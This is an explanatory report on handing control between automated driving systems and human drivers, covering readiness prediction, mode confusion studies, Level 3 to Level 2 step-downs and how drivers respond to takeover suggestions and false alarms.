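China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and trucks. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add further, more detailed provisions.

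The system must not prevent the fallback user from intervening during the minimum risk manoeuvre. A driver who responds late can therefore still intervene after the system has begun to stop the car.

### Predicting readiness

Researchers have tried to go beyond simple checks by training models to predict how well a driver will take over. They first have to define readiness, and their definition affects what the models' accuracy figures mean.

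Deo and Trivedi (2019), in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, asked people to watch recordings of drivers on Californian freeways and rate how ready they looked. A model then estimated those ratings from the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet, with an average error of 0.449 points on a five-point scale. The estimates were close to the observers' ratings, but those ratings could be wrong. Both the observers and the model may rate a driver as ready when the driver is daydreaming with both hands on the wheel.

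Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting driver takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, instead measured how people drove after a request. Their model combined heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements with data on the traffic situation to predict, before the request, whether the takeover would be good or bad. It was right 84.3% of the time, but its F1 score was only 64.0%. The F1 score reflects how many cases of one type a model finds and how many false alarms it raises, and leaves out the cases it correctly rules out. If that score refers to bad takeovers, the model correctly predicted a bad takeover in about 14% of all cases and was wrong in about 16%.

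*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) reports 96% accuracy in predicting whether a driver intended to take over, 93% for the category of takeover time and 83% for takeover quality. The model was least accurate on quality, which is the closest of the three to readiness.

If a car used a model with about 84% accuracy to decide who may drive, it could wrongly refuse many drivers. Suppose one driver in ten is unready when taking over, and the model is right 84% of the time for both ready and unready drivers. In 1,000 takeovers, it would block 84 of the 100 unready drivers and let 16 through. It would also block 144 of the 900 ready drivers, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

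Some of those mistakes would be minor. If the car is still driving safely and checks again a second later, a driver wrongly judged unready may notice only a short delay. A manufacturer could also use the prediction to decide when to prompt rather than whether to hand over. The car could notify a driver earlier if they seem deeply absorbed, and they would lose only a little reading time if the prediction was wrong. Given the error rates reported so far, this seems a better use of these models than using them to block a handover.

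### Should the car refuse to hand over?

The argument for refusing to hand over control is strongest when the automation can still drive. If a driver grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, it is safer for the car to keep control, because the driver might steer into the next lane. Waiting a few more seconds does almost no harm on a clear stretch of motorway. Even if the domain is about to end, a controlled stop may be safer than a confused driver at 130 km/h, depending on where the car would stop. The Scottish Law Commission also makes a separate recommendation on how to prevent dangerous interventions.

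On the other hand, the automation can be wrong about the road as well as about the driver. Suppose the driver looks up, sees a ladder in the lane that the car's sensors have missed, and steers left before the system has confirmed that the driver is attentive. At 120 km/h, a ladder 60 m ahead is 1.8 seconds away. A one-second gaze check would take more than half of that time, and until it finished, the car would block the only input that could avoid the ladder.

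These two cases overlap less than they might seem to. A driver who has seen the ladder must have looked at the road, so a quick and accurate gaze check should let that driver take over. A driver who is still reading has probably not seen any danger that the car has missed. The conflict arises when the check is slow, when the camera cannot see the driver's eyes, or when the standard is too demanding for an emergency. Waiting 15 seconds for a driver to rebuild a full picture of the traffic may be reasonable before a planned handover, but a driver can brake for a ladder without that full picture.

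Regulation No. 157 partly solves this by separating an intervention from a takeover. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's input overrides the system's speed control, whether or not the driver is attentive. The automation stays on unless the driver is also holding the wheel. Braking above a reasonable threshold also triggers a takeover request. The driver can therefore slow the car for the ladder without immediately becoming responsible for the rest of the driving task.

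Steering is more restricted. The driver must steer with enough force for long enough, and these thresholds must vary with factors that include whether the driver is attentive. A manufacturer can therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for someone looking at a phone to override the system by steering. This seems a sensible compromise, because an accidental knock with an elbow is less likely to meet the thresholds than a determined pull.

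The system may also reduce or suppress any driver input that it predicts would create an imminent risk of collision. If there is a car in the left lane, this could stop the driver from swerving into it. But if the system has not detected the ladder, it accounts only for the risk of hitting the car and will tend to keep the vehicle in its lane. The October proposal to let the automation retake full control when it assesses the driver's control as unsafe has the same weakness, because a swerve around an undetected object can look like bad driving.

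How much authority the car should have therefore depends on how often drivers intervene badly and how often they correct a mistake by the automation. Simulator studies with a visible obstacle and a working system cannot provide that comparison. Until manufacturers can provide it with data from real traffic, it makes sense to set strict conditions for completing a handover and much looser ones for letting the driver brake.

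## How do drivers lose track of who is driving?

A driver who is alert and watching the road can still be wrong about what the car is doing. In one form of this mode confusion, the driver thinks the car is steering when it is not. In another, the driver knows the car is steering but does not realize that someone has to supervise it.

Researchers first studied the problem in aircraft. An autopilot has different modes for climbing, cruising and approaching an airport, and it can change mode as conditions change. A pilot who believes the autopilot is managing the altitude may not notice that it has switched to another mode. Drivers now face a similar problem, because one car may offer cruise control, Level 3 automation and two kinds of Level 2, and may change between them several times in a trip.

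### Three causes

Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, trace mode confusion to three causes, one of which is that a driver may misread what the system is doing. For example, when a car slows down on a hill, the driver may assume that the cruise control has reacted to the traffic ahead, and then leave the braking to a system that has not detected the traffic.

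A driver may also not know how the system works. Someone who believes that automatic emergency braking responds to every obstacle will be surprised if it detects only vehicles. Finally, a driver may not realize what the system's limits mean for safety and, for instance, look away from the road at Level 2 when the system cannot handle a complicated merge.

These causes call for different remedies. A clearer display can help a driver who has misread the system, but it does little for one who knows the car is at Level 2 and reads a magazine anyway. That driver arguably understands the mode but misjudges the risk. Researchers often define "mode confusion" broadly enough to include such drivers, which makes their counts hard to compare.

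Some drivers do not know which systems their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a catalogue of standard equipment, all the cars had lane keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front. Yet 17.1% of the owners thought their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% thought it lacked lane keeping assistance. Owners who were right and confident had often used the systems before or had a dealer explain them.

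Every car in the survey had both systems, so the survey could detect only drivers who failed to report a system they had, not those who would make the more dangerous mistake of claiming a system they lacked.

### Measuring a belief

Mode confusion is hard to measure because researchers cannot directly observe who a driver believes is driving. They can ask drivers after the trip, but drivers may misunderstand the question or overrate their own understanding. They can also measure reaction times, heart rate, gaze or performance on a second task, but all of these also change when a driver is tired, distracted or overloaded. If a driver takes six seconds to respond to a takeover request, they may have thought the car would handle the situation or they may have been finishing a text message, and researchers cannot tell which from the reaction time alone.

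Asking drivers during the trip separates these explanations better. In *Who is driving*, De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) set out to design and test a way to measure mode confusion for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the SWOV team searched the manuals and owners' forums of two cars on the market for likely sources of confusion, then recreated them in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The team paused the simulation at chosen moments and asked participants which mode was active.

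This "freeze probe" records what drivers believe at that moment, before they can infer the answer from what happens next. The results were promising, but the pauses interrupt the drive, and a participant who has been asked once will probably check the display more often. The method is also best suited to detecting what SWOV calls transient mode confusion, which means not knowing whether a system is on. It can miss drivers who correctly answer "Level 2" but don't know what Level 2 requires.

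A method by Kurpiers and colleagues, also described in the Dutch study, therefore combines a questionnaire about what drivers know with data on where they look and how they drive. If a driver wrongly says that the car is at Level 3 and also stops watching the road, the two observations together are much stronger evidence of mode confusion than either alone. However, the combined method takes longer and is difficult to use with large groups.

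### Three road studies with a Tesla

The best-known road studies of mode confusion all used the Tesla Model S, a Level 2 car. In the earliest, published in 2017, Mica Endsley drove one for six months and recorded her own experiences. Mode confusion was her most frequent problem, partly because the lever for cruise control and steering assistance was directly below the indicator lever. Several times she meant to change lanes but the car sped up, and she had to intervene.

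One person's diary cannot show how common such mistakes are among other drivers. Endsley is also an expert on how people keep track of complex systems, so she probably noticed errors that others would have missed.

Banks and colleagues (2018) observed drivers on the road and found that they frequently assumed the car was in one mode when it was in another, even though they were alert and motivated to stay in control. This is evidence that mode confusion is distinct from inattention.

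In the study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), participants believed they were driving at Level 2 when the car was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving it entirely themselves. A 51-year-old man did not realise that the car wasn't steering until he had to steer it along the lane himself, and he then saw that the blue Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard. Others found out when a researcher in the car asked about it. Without the researcher, some of these mistakes would probably have lasted longer.

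Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, point out that Wilson's drivers failed to notice an accidental switch-off even when the car signalled it with both a sound and a change on the display. The drivers more often noticed from the car's speed, for example when it did not slow down as they expected.

According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, none of the mode confusion in the three studies led to a hazard. The studies are also between six and nine years old, and the position of a lever in one model is weak evidence about current cars. But drivers often discovered their mistakes from how the car moved, and in any car that works only if the change of mode also changes how the car drives.

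### Crashes at Level 2

Mohammad and colleagues write that mode confusion has been associated with fatal crashes. Official investigations provide clear evidence that drivers relied too much on Level 2 systems, but much weaker evidence that they were mistaken about which mode was active.

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot switched on steered into the area between the main lanes and an exit and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond. It concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on the system.

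The driver had experienced the car steering towards the same area on earlier trips, so simple ignorance of the system's limits is an unlikely explanation. The driver may have known that Autopilot was on and needed supervision, and looked away anyway. The investigation therefore shows that the driver wrongly relied on Autopilot, but not that the driver was mistaken about which mode the car was in.

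NHTSA's larger investigation of Autopilot, closed in April 2024, came closer to the problem that Wilson observed. It reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups. In 211, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance, for example by moving the wheel.

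Some of the drivers in those 111 crashes may have believed that the car was still steering. The car's data can show that the driver turned the wheel and the assistance switched off, but not what the driver thought afterwards. A driver who knocked the wheel while reaching for a phone could leave the same record, so the data can't show how many of the 111 crashes involved mode confusion.

### When one car offers both levels

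Switching between levels of automation seems to make mode confusion worse. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), cited in the Swedish study by Kim and colleagues, drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when only Level 2 was available.

Kim and colleagues observed the same difficulty on a public road near Gothenburg in September 2022. Sixteen people, all used to adaptive cruise control, drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h. They could switch on Level 2 themselves. On certain stretches the car also offered Level 3, which a hidden driver in the back seat simulated. Before setting off, they received an explanation of both levels similar to what a buyer might get at a dealership.

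| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, which required hands on | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Keeping one's hands on the wheel at Level 3 is harmless, though one driver who did so was still trying to work out how the two systems differed. Taking them off at Level 2 is more serious. In two of the 11 cases where this happened, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test whether the car would steer. In the other nine, the driver may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions or carried over a habit from Level 3.

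The confusion after a takeover request is clearer, because the drivers described it themselves. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. All three were confused at their first takeover request, so people may learn quickly what their car does. With only 16 drivers, however, the true rate of this confusion could plausibly be from about 4% to 46%.

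In a larger survey, *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people who would be in control after the driver braked, steered, pressed the accelerator or received a takeover request. Most understood that braking made them responsible for speed and that steering made them responsible for steering. Respondents disagreed about the rest, such as whether the car would still control its speed after the driver steered.

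Respondents expected the automation to remain responsible more often at Level 3 than at Level 2. More than 99% said that drivers would keep their hands on the wheel after every kind of intervention at Level 2, compared with 60% to 95% at Level 3, depending on the intervention. These answers suggest that a driver coming out of Level 3 is more likely to leave part of the driving to the car, although people may act differently in a moving car than they say they would in an online questionnaire.

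### Testing a BMW with both levels

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, conducted one of the few studies of a production car with both levels. The Dutch infrastructure ministry wanted to know whether an existing safety standard could help authorities assess how a car communicates with its driver before approving it.

The ISO 21448 standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. In the standard, such a weakness is called a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, here the fog, is called a triggering condition. TNO applied the same idea to messages, where a display can work perfectly and still mislead the driver.

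The method starts with the owner's manual, which the assessor uses to list the car's modes and the conditions for each, then to draw a diagram of the changes between them. The assessor breaks each change down into the messages and actions that pass between car and driver, and considers three ways each message could fail: the driver does not notice it, notices it but does not think about what it means, or misinterprets it. The driver's actions can fail in the same ways; for example, the car may not detect a hand on the wheel. Finally, the assessor tests the most doubtful cases on the road.

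TNO tried the method on paper with a Mercedes-Benz EQS and then on the road near Düsseldorf with a BMW 740d. The BMW has two Level 2 modes: Assisted Driving Mode, in which the driver must hold the wheel, and Assisted Driving Mode Plus, in which the driver may let go but must watch the road. Its Level 3 mode, Personal Pilot, lets the driver let go and look away in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. Drivers therefore cannot tell from having their hands free whether they may also look away.

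The testers first had trouble moving from the hands-on mode to the hands-off one. The manual says the car offers the hands-off mode "automatically", so they expected it to start by itself, but the display only showed that the mode was ready, and it started when the driver let go of the wheel. The on-screen message described a comfortable position for the hands near the wheel but did not directly tell the driver to let go. The green lights on the steering wheel, which should have marked both Level 2 modes, also stayed off, although the testers had enabled them.

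This mistake was fairly harmless, because the testers thought the car was doing less than it could. The more serious one happened at the end of Level 3. Within seconds of a driver switching on Personal Pilot, the queue began to move faster and the car requested a takeover. As the gap ahead grew, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. The driver's hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect them, and the accelerator worked only after the driver gripped the wheel firmly.

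The car was following Regulation No. 157's rule about holding the wheel, which prevents a stray foot from ending automated driving. But here the rule meant that a driver trying to take over could not control the speed and was not told why. TNO suggests a spoken or audible warning that the driver also needs to grip the wheel. This would keep the protection and remove most of the confusion. Other drivers in the tests took over without difficulty when they had no urgent need to brake or accelerate.

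In another test, the car approached roadworks and displayed a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder. The car then suddenly issued a takeover request with a sound and flashing lights, and the driver, who had been watching the road, responded promptly. Van der Ploeg and colleagues argue that a driver looking at a phone could have missed the message and then had very little time. That is plausible, but it did not happen in the test. The driver also knew that the car was at Level 3, so the misunderstanding was about time rather than mode.

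The reason for a request may be just as unclear. The manual lists more than 30 conditions for Personal Pilot, including a dry road, mobile reception, enough washer fluid for the sensors and a driver who is not wearing gloves.

The tests were a trial of the method rather than a measurement of the car. TNO did not count how often drivers became confused or estimate how likely that confusion was to cause a crash, although ISO 21448 requires an assessment of risk. It examined two mode changes in detail and acknowledges that its list of tests probably missed some triggering conditions. The testers also knew what they were looking for, whereas an ordinary owner may not have read the manual or may expect the car to work like another make.

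Because of these gaps, an approval authority could use the method to list weaknesses for the manufacturer to fix, but not to determine which matter most. TNO suggests that an authority could ask the manufacturer for "irrefutable proof" that the possible weaknesses do not occur. No manufacturer could prove that for every driver, so an agreed limit on how often the weaknesses may occur would be more practical.

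### Dropping from Level 3 to Level 2

In one of TNO's tests, the driver went from Level 2 to Level 3, and when Level 3 ended, the car returned to manual driving. Regulation No. 157 does not allow an automated lane keeping system to hand over automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. A manufacturer might prefer the car to step down from Level 3 to Level 2 and keep steering and controlling its speed.

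The danger of a step-down is that the car feels the same afterwards. When a car returns to manual driving, a driver who has not understood the change will soon notice, because the car slows down or drifts in its lane. Wilson's participant discovered his mistake this way. After a step-down, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance as before. The only change is that the driver now has to watch for whatever the system cannot handle.

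Suppose the driver from the earlier examples looks up from the magazine when the message appears, sees the car following the lane and goes back to reading. The Level 2 warnings should catch this after a while. They are less likely to catch a driver who keeps looking ahead but assumes the car will alert them if they need to take over. That driver would pass a gaze check but may still react too late to a stopped truck.

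On 3 December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed that the new UN rules permit a fallback from automated to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In May 2026, the drafting group still listed such transitions among the existing items to amend or improve in its future work, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

There are good reasons for the car to step down to Level 2 instead of handing over all of the driving at once. A driver who has just looked up from a magazine would not have to steer, control the speed and rebuild a picture of the traffic all at the same time. Level 3 also often ends for reasons unrelated to the car's ability to steer. BMW's Personal Pilot ends when the queue speeds up beyond 60 km/h, but BMW's hands-on Level 2 mode works at up to 180 or 210 km/h, depending on the equipment. If the car switched everything off at that moment, the driver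 would have the extra work of switching most of it back on at a bad time. Some drivers, including two in Gothenburg, already expect the car to return to Level 2.

The best argument against stepping down from Level 3 to Level 2 is that a single rule is easier to learn. If Level 3 always ends in manual driving, a driver who has taken over never has to work out which tasks the car is still doing. Kim and colleagues favour this rule whatever mode the driver was using before, and report that most people in the earlier survey preferred to go from Level 3 to manual driving after a takeover request. A step-down would also require people to supervise the car right after half an hour of not doing so, and five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 when they should not have.

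The safety of a step-down to Level 2 depends largely on why Level 3 is ending. If a queue has cleared on a dry motorway, Level 2 can probably continue, and the driver has some time to adjust. If roadworks are ahead, the Level 2 system may soon reach its own limits, and the driver would face a second change within seconds of the first. A rule that allowed a step-down only in the first situation would be safer in principle, but drivers would have to learn that the same request can lead to two different modes.

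A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by making the driver take over completely before switching on Level 2 with a button. This takes a moment of effort, but pressing the button reminds the driver that the mode has changed. If regulators permit an automatic step-down from Level 3 to Level 2, which removes that reminder, the car should at least require the driver to hold the wheel and watch the road before the change. It should also use a different colour, sound and message for Level 2 than for Level 3.

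## What do drivers do when taking over is only suggested?

There is little direct evidence on this, because most takeover experiments make the takeover compulsory. The simulated car is usually heading for something it cannot handle, so a driver who declines the prompt crashes or fails the task. Even in Holländer and Pfleging's study, where the car could have driven on past the motorway exit, participants were instructed to take the exit. The remaining evidence comes mainly from drivers who take over unprompted, one simulator study that let drivers refuse, and research on how people respond to other advice from a car.

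### Taking over without a prompt

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most of the takeovers that drivers started themselves were voluntary rather than necessary. The drivers mostly wanted to adjust how the car was driving, in situations unrelated to traffic. Those who did this more often were less satisfied with the system. Whether a driver accepts a takeover suggestion may therefore depend partly on how much they like the car's driving.

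*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) compares voluntary takeovers with compulsory ones. The 104 participants wore headsets and made 304 takeovers in varying weather, light and traffic, half of them while doing another task. In the compulsory takeovers, the car alerted the driver to a problem such as a crash ahead. In the voluntary ones, termed "discretionary" in the study, drivers decided to take over without any prompt, so the experiment does not test how drivers respond to a suggestion.

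In the four seconds after their first takeover, drivers who had chosen to take over averaged 85 km/h, compared with 76 km/h for those who had to. Those who had chosen also slowed about half as sharply and scored about 40% lower on two measures of instability. However, drivers in the compulsory takeovers also faced a hazard, which could explain the whole apparent advantage of free choice.

Ansar and Farooq conclude that responses varied more when the choice was free, but their figures are mixed. Drivers differed more from one another in compulsory takeovers on five of eight measures of how the car moved after the first takeover, although one of the five differences was tiny. They differed more in voluntary takeovers on the other three, which cover how much the acceleration varied and how abruptly it changed. Ratings of mental workload were also more spread out among people who made only voluntary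 takeovers than among those who made only compulsory ones. The median rating was about the same in both groups, so a free choice does not make the takeover easy for everyone. In voluntary takeovers, workload was also higher for drivers who had been doing another task, and it rose slightly with each further takeover, which is a mild reason not to suggest takeovers often.

### Permission to refuse

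Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, came closest to testing a takeover suggestion. They told 30 drivers in a simulator that complying with the car's takeover requests was optional. If a driver declined, the car avoided the obstacle by itself. A humanoid robot in the car made the requests, for events such as roadworks, fog and a tunnel. The robot gave half of the drivers only accurate information, but for the other half, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong.

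Drivers accepted 231 of the 240 requests. The share would probably be lower on the road. The robot said "please take over", which sounds like an instruction, and people who volunteer for a takeover experiment expect to take over. Each drive also lasted only about seven minutes, so drivers gained little by declining.

When the robot gave inaccurate information, drivers took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over after the spoken request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds when the information was accurate. Taylor and colleagues think drivers needed the extra time to check the robot's statements against the road. That delay is a disadvantage in an emergency, but drivers ought to check when taking over is only suggested.

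The few refusals are harder to interpret. On the first drive, the robot always gave the reason for a request, and drivers with the accurate and inaccurate robots refused about equally often. On the second, it gave the reason only if the driver asked, and drivers with the inaccurate robot refused more. The reported test result is consistent with four of the 15 drivers with the inaccurate robot refusing at least once, and none of the 15 with the accurate robot. Taylor and colleagues attribute the refusals to the missing reasons. But everyone made the two drives in the same order, so these four drivers may instead have stopped believing the robot after a whole drive of false information.

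In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) found that past experience also affected choices. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching a hazard, paused each one for nine seconds and asked, "Would you like to take over control?" In the first ten videos, the car either always handled the hazard or always failed. In the next 20, it failed once, four times or six times.

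The students' stated trust quickly adjusted to how often the car was failing, but their choices still depended on the first ten videos. Students who first saw the car succeed ten times more often made choices that matched its actual performance, which in these videos usually meant leaving it in control. A driver's first few weeks with a car could therefore influence how they respond to its suggestions for some time afterwards. However, the students were only watching videos and risked nothing by answering wrongly.

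### Following the car's advice

The most detailed study of how drivers weigh a car's advice is about manoeuvres rather than takeovers. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) began with a questionnaire for 315 people in China. It described a possible collision at a junction, a slow vehicle that the driver could overtake, and a choice between a short and a long route. In each case the car advised one of two actions, and respondents were to assume that the advice was always right. They rated the gain or loss from every combination of advice and action on a scale from −10, for outcomes such as causing a death, to 10, for outcomes such as saving a life. Zero meant no gain or loss.

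| The car's advice | Average rating for following it | Average rating for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Evade | 5.57 | −3.96 |
| Do not evade | 2.77 | 0.25 |
| Overtake | 3.92 | −2.74 |
| Do not overtake | 3.72 | 0.55 |
| Take the short route | 3.59 | −1.92 |
| Take the long route | 4.15 | −0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues then used these ratings to calculate what each choice is worth when the advice may be wrong. Suppose the car advises against evading, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. The expected values are

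evading = 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*)

not evading = 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*)

When the car advises against evading, a driver who evades anyway loses a little time if the car is right but avoids a collision if it is wrong. Following the advice therefore has the higher expected value only if the car is right more than about 79% of the time. If the car is right 60% of the time, the expected value is 2.4 for evading and 0.1 for not evading. At 90%, it is 0.8 for evading and 2.1 for not evading.

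If the car advises the driver to evade, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 21%. On these ratings, a warning is worth following even from a poor system, but an all-clear is worth following only if the system is good.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight, because the ratings measure what people said they preferred, not how safe each choice is. A rating of −3.96 is mild for a possible crash. If that rating were −10, the 79% threshold would rise to 86%. Respondents gave overtaking against the car's advice a slightly positive rating, although the description warned that it could cause an accident.

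### With and without time to think

Zhang and colleagues then gave 54 people suggestions in a driving simulator. A voice stated the system's accuracy (60%, 90% or 99%), and the car drove itself for 15 to 60 seconds before making a suggestion about one of the same three tasks. Participants chose by pressing one of two keys, with no time limit, and took 3.5 seconds on average. The researchers valued each choice using the questionnaire ratings and found that participants came within about 15% of the best achievable total.

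Participants followed more suggestions as the stated accuracy rose, but the share they followed was always lower than the stated accuracy. Judging by the ratings, following every suggestion was the better choice in all three tasks when accuracy was 90% or 99%. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from people who heard that one suggestion in ten would be wrong and so refused one in ten, even though they didn't know which one was wrong.

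Another 54 people made the same choices under time limits, with the stated accuracy fixed at 90%. They fell 24% short of the best achievable value when they had 2.5 seconds to decide, 38% short with 1.5 seconds, and 49% short with half a second.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with half a second made more cautious choices about overtaking and routes, but in the collision task they followed the car's advice more often. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." These results are more mixed than the summary in the paper's introduction, where Zhang and colleagues write that drivers under time pressure chose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. Participants under time pressure seem to have followed a simple rule instead of weighing the options, sometimes choosing caution and sometimes doing what the car suggested. A driver who gets a takeover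 suggestion at the last moment might likewise accept it without considering whether they are ready to drive.

The experiments differed greatly from a real takeover. In the untimed experiment, the display froze after each suggestion, so the traffic did not come closer while participants thought. They never found out whether a choice had led to a collision, and they pressed a key instead of steering or braking. Above all, the suggestions concerned which manoeuvre to make, not who should drive. The 3.5 seconds therefore do not show how long a driver reading a magazine needs to consider a takeover suggestion. The finding most likely to apply to real takeovers is that people choose worse when they have very little time.

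### How many suggestions would be needless?

The calculation above treats the system's accuracy as the probability that a particular suggestion is right. The two can be very different when the event that justifies a suggestion is rare.

A hypothetical car with no destination in its navigation system checks at every exit for signs that the driver wants to leave the motorway. The driver wants to leave at 2% of the exits. The car detects 95% of these and wrongly prompts at 5% of the others. In 10,000 checks, it would prompt correctly 190 times, miss 10 exits that the driver wanted, and prompt wrongly 490 times.

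| | Driver wants the exit | Driver does not want the exit |
|---|---|---|
| The car suggests taking over | 190 | 490 |
| The car stays silent | 10 | 9,310 |

The car is right in 95% of its checks, but only 190 of its 680 takeover suggestions, about 28%, are useful. A driver who accepted them all would make more than two needless takeovers for every useful one.

Whether a 28% chance of being right is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a prompt. Based on the questionnaire ratings, following a warning to evade a collision is justified if the warning has at least a 21% chance of being right, so 28% is enough. For the choice between two routes, which is more like a motorway exit, the same calculation gives thresholds of 44% and 56%, so drivers would be right to ignore exit prompts that are correct only 28% of the time.

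Improving the detector enough would be hard, because its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for nine in ten suggestions to be useful. It is easier to check only where a useful suggestion is likely. If the car checked only exits that the driver often uses, and the driver wanted to take 20% of them, about 83% of its suggestions would be useful with the same detector. If the driver enters a destination, the car hardly has to guess. Weather and missing lane markings remain difficult, because knowing the destination doesn't help the car predict things like whether the rain will last.

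### How drivers react to false prompts

A false takeover request seems to do little immediate harm to the next takeover. *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) describes a simulator study of 60 drivers in which the car made the right decision at 93%, 80% or 60% of the events on an 18-minute drive. Its mistakes were takeover requests with nothing ahead and obstacles it failed to report. After a false request, drivers responded to the next one about 0.14 seconds sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. They responded 0.41 seconds more slowly after a missed obstacle.

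When the system was only 80% or 60% reliable, false requests also damaged trust less than missed obstacles did. After several mistakes of either kind, correct warnings improved trust but never fully restored it. However, these drivers faced an event about once a minute, which gave them good reason to stay alert, so someone who gets two needless prompts a week may react differently.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports a test with longer gaps between prompts. In it, 49 people rode around a test track for 40 minutes in a car that seemed to drive itself, while they read, answered emails or did something else they chose. After several uneventful laps, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause and others got one with a message about a sensor malfunction. After the unexplained request, the share of time they spent watching the traffic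 and the car's controls rose from 35% to about 44%. The explained request had a similar effect. Trust fell overall, but not significantly more in the group without an explanation.

After a single needless prompt, drivers watched the road more closely, which is good for safety but took away some of the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to provide. Four people apparently made no attempt to take over when prompted. They had not had time to get used to false alarms, so habituation cannot be the only reason drivers fail to respond.

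An earlier experiment on the same track, described in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), compared a false alarm with three situations in which the car should have warned the driver but did not. The 36 participants handled the false alarm well, whether or not they were busy with a task on a tablet. Without a warning, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among those with the tablet, depending on the situation, and 24% to 61% among those who were only watching. A manufacturer should therefore accept some false alarms to avoid missing a hazard. At an exit, a missed suggestion only leads to a detour, so there is much less reason to accept false alarms.

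None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether drivers start to ignore prompts after months of needless ones. Forster and colleagues cite earlier research in which false alarms reduced compliance with urgent warnings, which gives some reason to expect that they would. Zhang and colleagues also tested eight people with beeps before every suggestion, before none, or only in situations where previous participants had tended to choose badly. They achieved 79% of the best possible value with selective beeps, compared with 41% with beeps every time and 29% with none. One participant said constant beeping made them indifferent to it.

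That may be habituation, although each person made only 12 choices under each condition. The 29% without beeps is also far below the 51% in the previous experiment when participants had only half a second to decide. With so few people, much of the difference could be chance.

### When a suggestion helps

Suggesting a takeover is useful mainly because the car can do it early, while the driver still has time to think. Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, tested how much notice drivers need before a motorway exit. Thirty people played a game on their phones while a simulated car drove on a laptop screen. Between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit, the car asked them to take over, and they pressed the space bar when they wanted control. Tan and Zhang then asked them about the surrounding traffic.

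Drivers knew more about the traffic when they had more notice, but the benefit levelled off at 16 to 30 seconds. Tan and Zhang also considered drivers' own ratings of readiness, workload and trust, and recommend 25 to 30 seconds of notice. At 120 km/h, that is about 830 to 1,000 metres before the exit. A suggestion would need to come somewhat earlier, because the driver also has to decide whether to accept it.

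Drivers given extra time do not always choose carefully. Participants waited longer when they had more notice, but some still took over early, before they had learned enough about the traffic. In a study by Wörle and colleagues that Tan and Zhang cite, the first of several prompts came 60 seconds ahead, and drivers took between 3.3 and 50.4 seconds to respond. A car that offers a choice must therefore still check that the driver is ready before handing over control.

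An early suggestion could also reduce the number of urgent requests. If 100 drivers approach roadworks and 60 accept a suggestion a minute beforehand, only 40 will need a request. But the total number of prompts rises from 100 to 140, and the 40 who declined may mistake the request for another suggestion. They may also put off preparing because they expect a second prompt, as some drivers apparently did in the monitoring-request experiment. No study described here measured whether suggestions reduce urgent requests or make drivers respond to them less reliably.

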